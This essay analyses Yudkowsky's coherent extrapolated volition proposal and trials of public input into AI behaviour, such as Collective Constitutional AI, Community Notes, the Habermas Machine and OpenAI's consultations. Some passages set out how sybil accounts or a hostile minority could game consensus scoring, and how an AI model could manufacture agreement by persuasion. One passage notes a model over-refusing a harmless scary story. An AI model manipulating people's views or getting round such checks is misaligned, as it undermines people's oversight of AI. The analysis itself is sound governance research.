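Corruption can raise a group's score, as it can under any weighting by strength of feeling. Fanatics also tend to have little muddle, while people who are still thinking about a question may have a lot. Dai feared that people with simple, fixed values would win a contest of manipulation, and they would have an advantage here too, unless extrapolation first made them less certain.

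### Why a no needs less agreement

Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. He reasoned that preventing one narrow range of futures takes less influence over the world than steering humanity into one. If there are 1,000 equally likely futures, preventing one of them takes about 0.0014 bits of influence. Bringing one about means ruling out the other 999, which takes about 10 bits, roughly 7,000 times as much.

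As extrapolation moves further from people's present selves, its approvals should also lose weight faster than its objections. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this justifies encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. A warning that people will regret something deserves attention even if they can't yet understand the reasons.

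The difference between yes and no is less clear in practice. A group that can block every river policy except giving farms 80% of the water has in effect chosen 80%. To prevent this, the system would have to add up a group's vetoes and require more agreement as the total grew. The difference also depends on how an action is described. Abolishing slavery prevents a wrong but also remakes an economy, so a designer could hold it to the standard for a no or the standard for a yes.

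### Which corruptions get through

Perfect extrapolation would remove all corruption by definition, but a real system could only approximate it. Some values that people would keep after reflection may also be terrible for others. Whether the system acts on a bad value depends on why people hold it and how many share it.

Values that rest on false beliefs should be the easiest to correct. If a farmer wants 90% of the river because a salesman told him that an underground lake refills it, he should want less once he learns there is no lake. In *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an online discussion, one participant argued that Catholicism would not survive reflection because it is false, so a Catholic and someone who values only pleasure would probably not end up disagreeing. The al-Qaeda programmers expected reflection to lead everyone to Islam. These predictions can't both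 be right, but if either is, knowledge would reduce disagreement.

However, a feeling may outlast the belief that caused it. Germans who went to school under the Nazis were still more anti-Semitic than other Germans half a century later, although the facts had long been easy to find. This doesn't refute the proposal, which imagines people who have accepted the facts, not people who could have looked them up. But it is a reason to doubt that correcting a belief always removes the hatred it caused.

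One ruler's peculiar cruelty might survive extrapolation, but it would fail the coherence requirement because nearly all of the other eight billion people clearly oppose him. Cruelty shared by 1% of people would fail too. If the system does nothing when people fail to agree, that 1% also couldn't gain by threatening the rest, as they could in the parliament that Cederborg criticised.

A bias that nearly everyone holds easily passes the coherence requirement. Suppose that, even after extrapolation, 95% of people would still ignore the suffering of animals when it was convenient, with a strength of 0.7 and a clarity of 0.9. Their score is about 0.6, compared with 0.045 for a passionate 5% who object. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that anyone trying to align AI must consider whether natural selection has made some of our values unreliable. All humans share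 that history, so agreement among them can't rule this out. Learning about that history might lead people to distrust some of their values, but they would have to judge them by other values with the same origin.

Manufactured agreement also passes the coherence requirement. Suppose a population is evenly split on a question, and a popular AI model then persuades most of the opponents, leaving 90% in favour. If both sides care equally, the scores go from a tie to nine to one. Extrapolation would reverse this only if the persuasion relied on mistakes that people would recognise. People persuaded by false claims would switch back, but people might keep their new view if the AI had instead changed what they notice or admire.

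### Growing up together

The fourth change makes agreement weaker evidence that a view is sound. Suppose each extrapolated person has a 60% chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and 90 out of 100 give the same one. If they reached their views independently, and neither answer was more likely to begin with, the odds that the 90 are right are

(0.6/0.4)⁹⁰⁻¹⁰ = 1.5⁸⁰

or more than a hundred trillion to one. Now suppose the 100 people form ten equal groups, and everyone in a group adopts the view of its most persuasive member. The same 90 votes then represent only nine independent opinions against one, and the odds fall to 1.5⁸, or about 26 to one. If all 100 follow a single person, they will be unanimous, but the odds that they are right are only three to two.

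Yudkowsky included this change because people shape one another and some social forces make them kinder. He allowed that the system might leave out social influences not worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash television. But if the extrapolated people decide which influences to leave out, those influences may already have affected their judgment. Arbital's later summary of the conditions covers knowledge, thinking, self-knowledge and self-control but does not mention growing up together.

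Measuring spread would catch some of these errors. If the result depends on who happens to speak first, it is unpredictable, and the system should not act on it. But measuring spread would not catch a mistaken argument that persuades people every time.

In Arbital's account, the extrapolated people consider all the arguments, including any of the wrong but extremely persuasive ones that worried Dai. Human minds are similar, so an argument that exploits a weakness in one person may work on most people, and the system would then count the result as agreement. The extrapolated people are also better at judging whether an argument is valid. This should help with arguments that have a checkable flaw, but moral philosophers often disagree about what counts as a flaw. The page also includes a warning that a simulated future could contain things that would hack the mind of anyone who looked at it.

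The extrapolation method could itself introduce an error into all the predictions, and checking whether they agree would not reveal it. Yudkowsky did not want the system to model people in such detail that the models became conscious, but he worried that less detailed models might be systematically biased.

### Whether reflection brings people closer

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to increase agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. Stuart Armstrong's *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014) predicts the opposite. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. They differ more in how they vote, and most of all in how they would redesign the universe given complete power, where one person's ideal is likely to be terrible to another. The further the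 system extrapolates, the more it relies on these grand ideals, and the harder agreement becomes. Armstrong would therefore first find the coherent part of what people want now, then extrapolate it.

But this would discard whatever people disagree about today before reflection could change their minds. A system that worked this way in 1688 would have dropped the case against slavery at the first step. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate far enough to discover which of our ordinary customs people will one day see as we see slavery.

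In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, a defender of the original order replied that ideologies matter most when people imagine ideal worlds in the abstract, whereas the system would mostly examine how they would respond to concrete situations they were living through. Another commenter expected people to compromise on shared aims, as they seem to have done increasingly over history. A third pointed out that people who live together quickly come to behave alike, but their values converge much more slowly. If that is right, a long history of cooperation does not show that people would still agree once they no longer needed one another.

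Since nobody knows how far to extrapolate, Yudkowsky would allow the system a limited search. It could extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes agreed with one another and did not conflict with any long-distance vetoes. If this failed, it could try the steps in one other order. If that failed too, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

The search has to be small because the method will sometimes produce false agreement. If each version of the procedure independently had a 5% chance of doing so, two versions would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false agreement, and a dozen would have a 46% chance. Arbital also warns against a dozen attempts, since the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky's limit allows more versions than it appears to, because "how far to extrapolate" can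 take many values.

### When little is left to act on

*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on governing superintelligent AI, criticises the proposal for its "rather strong assumptions about convergence and coherence". Yudkowsky has answered this kind of criticism by saying that "coherent" is an instruction, not a prediction. The system should act only on the coherent parts of people's volitions, and keep acceptable options open where those volitions could settle in several different places. If people turn out to agree on very little, the system does less rather than assuming agreement.

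For example, Arbital suggests that nearly everyone might want an AI system not to turn them into paperclips, but that they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The system should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to them. In the river valley, nearly everyone might agree that the river must not run dry but disagree about the farms' share of the water, with views ranging from 20% to 80%. The system would then stop anyone from draining the river and leave the rest to the residents. Yudkowsky likewise guessed that people would want the system to give emergency first aid rather than manage their future.

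This restraint limits the damage a corrupted target could do, but when the system leaves a question to people, whoever already has power over the matter decides it. If the farming company controls the sluice gates, a system that waits for agreement leaves the company in control.

According to Arbital, if a system found no agreement at all, even about staying alive, its builders would probably have chosen a silly definition of what people want, because there must be some way to help a large group. If two people ask for juice and there is no kind they both like, a helpful person might toss a coin to decide whose preference to follow, then bring a kind that person likes and the other doesn't mind. This is sensible for juice, but a coin toss does not require agreement, and it brings back the problem of choosing an aggregation rule.

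### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky demoted the coherence rules within two days of writing them. He realised he had confused a good system to live under with a good starting point for choosing one. The rules suited the first purpose, but as a starting point they obstructed the rewriting he wanted to allow, because any large improvement would need an unrealistic degree of agreement. He now thought a strong enough win should suffice, and that the coherence rules belonged in the first version only if they did not get in its way. He left them in the essay, with the correction, to show that he was still working on the problem.

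The correction weakens the protection against shared corruption. Under the original rules, people with a common bias would have to meet a high standard each time they wanted the system to act. If they can replace the rules, they may need to meet it only once. But keeping the original rules would also preserve the programmers' mistakes. The better choice depends on whether serious error is more likely in a few programmers' design or in the extrapolated wishes of everyone else.

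Arbital states a looser condition. The system acts on people's extrapolated wishes to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. Strong preferences still get extra weight, but the page sets no separate standards for yes and no. It also calls the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and suggests that people might agree in advance to make it the target for a later system, after a more limited one had dealt with the immediate danger. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, presents the proposal as an attempt to be fair to everyone, but adds that people could argue endlessly about its principles and trade-offs.

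### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered adding a final yes-or-no inspection by a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, because a shared bias could pass the test. He was not sure whether a finished theory would require one.

The task is hard because even a good future would contain something that horrified the judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Rejecting whatever is shocking would block moral progress, but a judge who has learned to ignore shock might approve an atrocity.

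A panel would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects a good future 20% of the time and wrongly approves a bad one 30% of the time. With five independent judges, any of whom can veto a future, the panel approves a bad future about 0.2% of the time but rejects a good one 67% of the time. If the judges share a prejudice, adding more of them changes both figures much less.

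A judge who can talk to the programmers can demand changes in return for a yes. To prevent this, Arbital suggests cutting off all other communication if the answer is no, for example by putting the judge in a room with explosives that detonate on a no. This would stop the bargaining, but it would also give the judge a strong reason to say yes in order to survive.

Another option is to give the veto to an extrapolated version of the judge, who might understand the plan better. Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes how this could fail. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, and their procedure extrapolates something derived from the judge's neurons that is not the judge. This entity knows that it isn't human and feels it has no right to stop a human project, so it approves an AI system that goes on to hurt the real judge. The scenario is far-fetched,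 but it shows that an extrapolated judge may be unable to catch a mistake that affects both its own extrapolation and everyone else's.

Cederborg also examines the requirement that extrapolated people approve of the procedure that produced them. This resembles Yudkowsky's wish for the process to be consistent under reflection. The requirement could exclude people who had noticed something wrong with the procedure, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

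Cederborg does not oppose a final veto, which might catch technical failures. He compares it to a seat belt, which is dangerous if the driver thinks it makes him safe in any crash. The designers could also remove the veto. If the judge kept saying no while a rival team prepared to launch something worse, the designers might decide that the judge was malfunctioning and go ahead without one.

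## What trials of public input and cross-group agreement have shown

Nobody can extrapolate a person's volition yet, so nobody has tested the coherence requirement. Several organisations have tried a simpler, related rule, which counts a view only if groups that usually disagree both support it today. AI developers have also begun asking the public how their models should behave. The organisers mainly wanted to learn whether this kind of consultation was practical, so most of the trials provide little direct evidence about corrupted values, but they do show where a corrupted participant or organiser could have changed the result.

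### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans to help write rules for a language model. At the time, Anthropic trained its assistant partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a model used to judge which of two replies was better. The experiment replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public.

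In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements ("agree", "disagree" or "pass") and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

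The researchers made many choices of their own. They began with 21 seed statements, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. After participants added their own, the researchers removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. Most of their criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because a list of principles can't give a model the means to report anything, so that statement could not reach the final constitution however many people supported it.

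To choose among the rest, they used a Polis measure called group-aware consensus. The software compares how people voted, sorts those with similar records into groups, and estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement. The score is the product of those shares. This trial produced two groups, so the score was

P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers accepted statements that scored about 0.723 or higher. In the invented examples below, group A has 700 members and group B has 300.

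| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 98% | 60% | 87% | 0.59 | No |
| 99% | 74% | 92% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |

The first two statements are about equally popular overall, but the second fails because many people in group B, the smaller group, reject it. If 28% of group B (only 84 of the 1,000 people) withhold agreement, a statement fails even when everyone in group A supports it.

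The researchers set the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not from a theory of how much agreement is enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This made the two constitutions easier to compare, but a longer original would have let in more divisive statements. Chance also affected which statements near the cut-off were included. Each remaining statement received at most about 140 votes, so if the groups were similar in size, a typical score could easily have been 0.05 too high or too low. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off.

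Some statements failed because few people in either group liked them, including "AI should be an ordained minister". Others failed because the groups disagreed about them, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Like the coherence rules of 2004, the method leaves such disputes unresolved. A model still has to answer questions in which liberty and welfare conflict, and Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody or something must still use discretion when the principles in a constitution conflict.

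Unlike the coherence requirement, Polis uses people's present opinions and ignores how strongly they hold them. It therefore can't filter out a prejudice that both groups share. A statement scores highest when everybody agrees with it, even if they agree because they all heard the same broadcast.

### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

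The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability. The test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question can't be answered from the information given.

Other effects were less predictable. Participants had agreed that an AI should not be scary, probably thinking of threatening machines rather than fiction, and as a result the public's model refused to tell a user a scary story about death. Its answers to political questions were also two to three percentage points less like the opinions of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to take sides more often, in line with the public's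 wish for impartiality. Both examples show that a model can behave very differently from what people had in mind when they approved a principle. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

Anthropic decided how to use the result. According to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights.

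### Community Notes

Community Notes applies a similar test to factual claims on a much larger scale. Twitter, now X, introduced it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write notes that correct posts or add context, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The scoring method, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

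μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. Here μ is the average level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software works out this scale from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. What remains is iₙ, the note's support after allowing for viewpoint. In the basic version of the method, X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

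Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and there are two camps, at +1 and −1 on the scale. Ninety people from the first camp rate a note helpful, and ten from the second rate it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9. But the best fit to these ratings has fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.2, so the note stays hidden. Another note wins over 80% of each camp. Its average is only 0.8, but viewpoint explains none of its support, so iₙ is 0.5 and X publishes it. (The real software also applies a penalty that keeps these numbers small, which I have left out of the arithmetic.)

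Unlike a simple average, the method corrects for one camp having more participants. The notes it publishes are also quite accurate. In a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate.

Community Notes leaves many misleading posts without a public note. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and early 2025 and found that more than 90% of them never appeared publicly on X. Many of those were presumably poor, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections for which somebody had written an accurate note, and 74% of the posts had no public note. A rule that requires agreement produces no answer on many of the questions that most divide people, as critics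 expected of the coherence requirement.

Raters can also exploit the rule. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested it with simulated raters and found that a hostile minority of 5–20% could suppress helpful notes it targeted. In the example above, the second note needs average support of 70% across the two camps, so attackers who make up slightly more than an eighth of the raters in each camp can keep it hidden.

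Publishing a bad note takes more patience, because the attackers need accounts that the software places in the opposing camp. They could create these by rating ordinary notes as that camp does. In the simple arithmetic, seven such accounts would be enough to publish the first note, because only ten genuine members of the second camp had rated it. X has added checks to the basic method that would make this harder. But the example shows that agreement between opposed groups is good evidence only if the members of each group really belong to it.

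Fake participants could attack Polis in a similar way. If 100 of them voted so alike that the software made them a third group, they could bring any statement's score close to zero by rejecting it. Even if they rejected nothing, a third group would make a fixed cut-off harder to reach. Agreement of 86% in every group gives a score of 0.74 with two groups and 0.64 with three.

### The Habermas Machine

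Polis and Community Notes choose among texts that people have written, whereas Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a new text that a group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

1. The members of a small group each write a private opinion on a question of public policy.
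2. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a form of pairwise majority voting that also produces a winner when majorities go round in a circle.
4. The members read the winning statement and criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

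Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members tended to agree more after the process than before. The researchers also analysed the wording and found that successful statements incorporated dissenting criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in 2022, tested more directly whether each person's opinion counted. Without telling anyone, they sometimes left certain members' opinions out of what the model used to write its statement. Those members were more likely to reject the result, so the statements did depend on what individuals had written. This is reassuring about ordinary minority views, but people's acceptance of a statement doesn't show that their views affected what it recommends. A statement can please the 20 people who think fish suffer by mentioning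 their view, while recommending exactly what the other 980 wanted.

Carter Blair and Kate Larson (2025) proposed a method that looks for the statement most acceptable to a group's least satisfied member. In their experiments, it served that member better than the Habermas Machine did, but they used a language model in place of real people. The method favours whoever is hardest to please, so it could reward someone who exaggerates their objections.

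It is not clear what the increase in agreement means. Lorenz and colleagues found that people's estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. A mediator with a slight bias could bring people closer together by moving them all in the same direction. The system also doesn't check facts. To find out, the researchers would have to give some groups a mediator with a known bias and see whether the members noticed or corrected it.

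### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a survey about the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, and explained their choices.

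Participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI instructed its GPT-5 Thinking model to rank the same replies by applying the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. It is hard to know how much of that agreement comes from the Model Spec, because the document is open to interpretation and the model had already learned from human preferences. Where the document was unclear, the model may have relied on what people tend to like. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

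OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. A model searched for changes to the document that would bring its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated search missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals but did not ask participants whether the final versions reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to change its most fundamental rules.

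LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists the main decisions. OpenAI adopted a clarification that allows political content on any subject for "an unspecified or broad audience". Many participants wanted models to produce more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would allow erotica after all, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against critics.

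There is a good case for the refusal on political content, because participants ranked replies to one prompt at a time and had no particular reason to imagine a campaign sending millions of messages. Experiments suggest that tailoring adds little to AI persuasion, so the number of messages may be the greater danger. But the power to overrule a short-sighted public also lets a company overrule the public when the company's own values are at fault. OpenAI describes collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but the survey gave the public some influence and no control, because the company was free to set the results aside.

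In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further trial based on the same participants. It examined why people preferred one reply to another. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria that a reply might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the full dataset held about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt.

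The team then tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When one reply scored higher than another on the criteria, an individual participant preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, as one would expect if individual quirks partly cancel out.

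The short version leaves out minority views. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the reply to explain the practice's Islamic context, while another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version mentions neither religion nor the disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their sample.

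The full version has the opposite problem. It weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so if they gave it a 10, its weight is 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has the same weight, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. This makes the method a poor safeguard against idiosyncratic corruption. The researchers offer the scores as a way to examine disagreement and invite others to find better ones. Because they published the criteria, outsiders can at least see which values produced a score, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

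### Testing for corruption

None of these consultations on AI behaviour measured its own resistance to shared corruption or an organised attack, and neither did the moral graph trial, which also drew on Americans' views. The closest evidence is the simulation of hostile raters on Community Notes.

A developer could test how hard it is to manipulate public input by hiring a team to push a particular principle into a constitution and recording how many accounts and how much money the team needed. It might not need much of either, because AI-generated respondents can now pass nearly all the usual checks. Huang and colleagues recruited participants through a survey company in 2023, before this was possible.

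To test for shared corruption, a developer would have to deliberately bias some participants in a known direction. For example, a random half of the participants could use a writing assistant with a hidden bias for a few weeks before everyone voted, and the developer could then compare the constitutions that the two halves produced. The bias would have to concern something harmless, because in the earlier experiments with biased assistants, telling people about the bias afterwards did not undo its effect.

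Suppose 80% of each of two opposed groups on Polis agree with a statement, so that it scores 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) and fails. If propaganda wins over a third of the dissenters in one group, agreement there rises to 87%, but the statement scores only 0.69 and still fails. If the same propaganda reaches both groups, the score rises to 0.75 and the statement passes. Requiring opposed groups to agree therefore offers some protection against propaganda in a newspaper that only one side reads, but much less against propaganda from a chatbot that both sides use.
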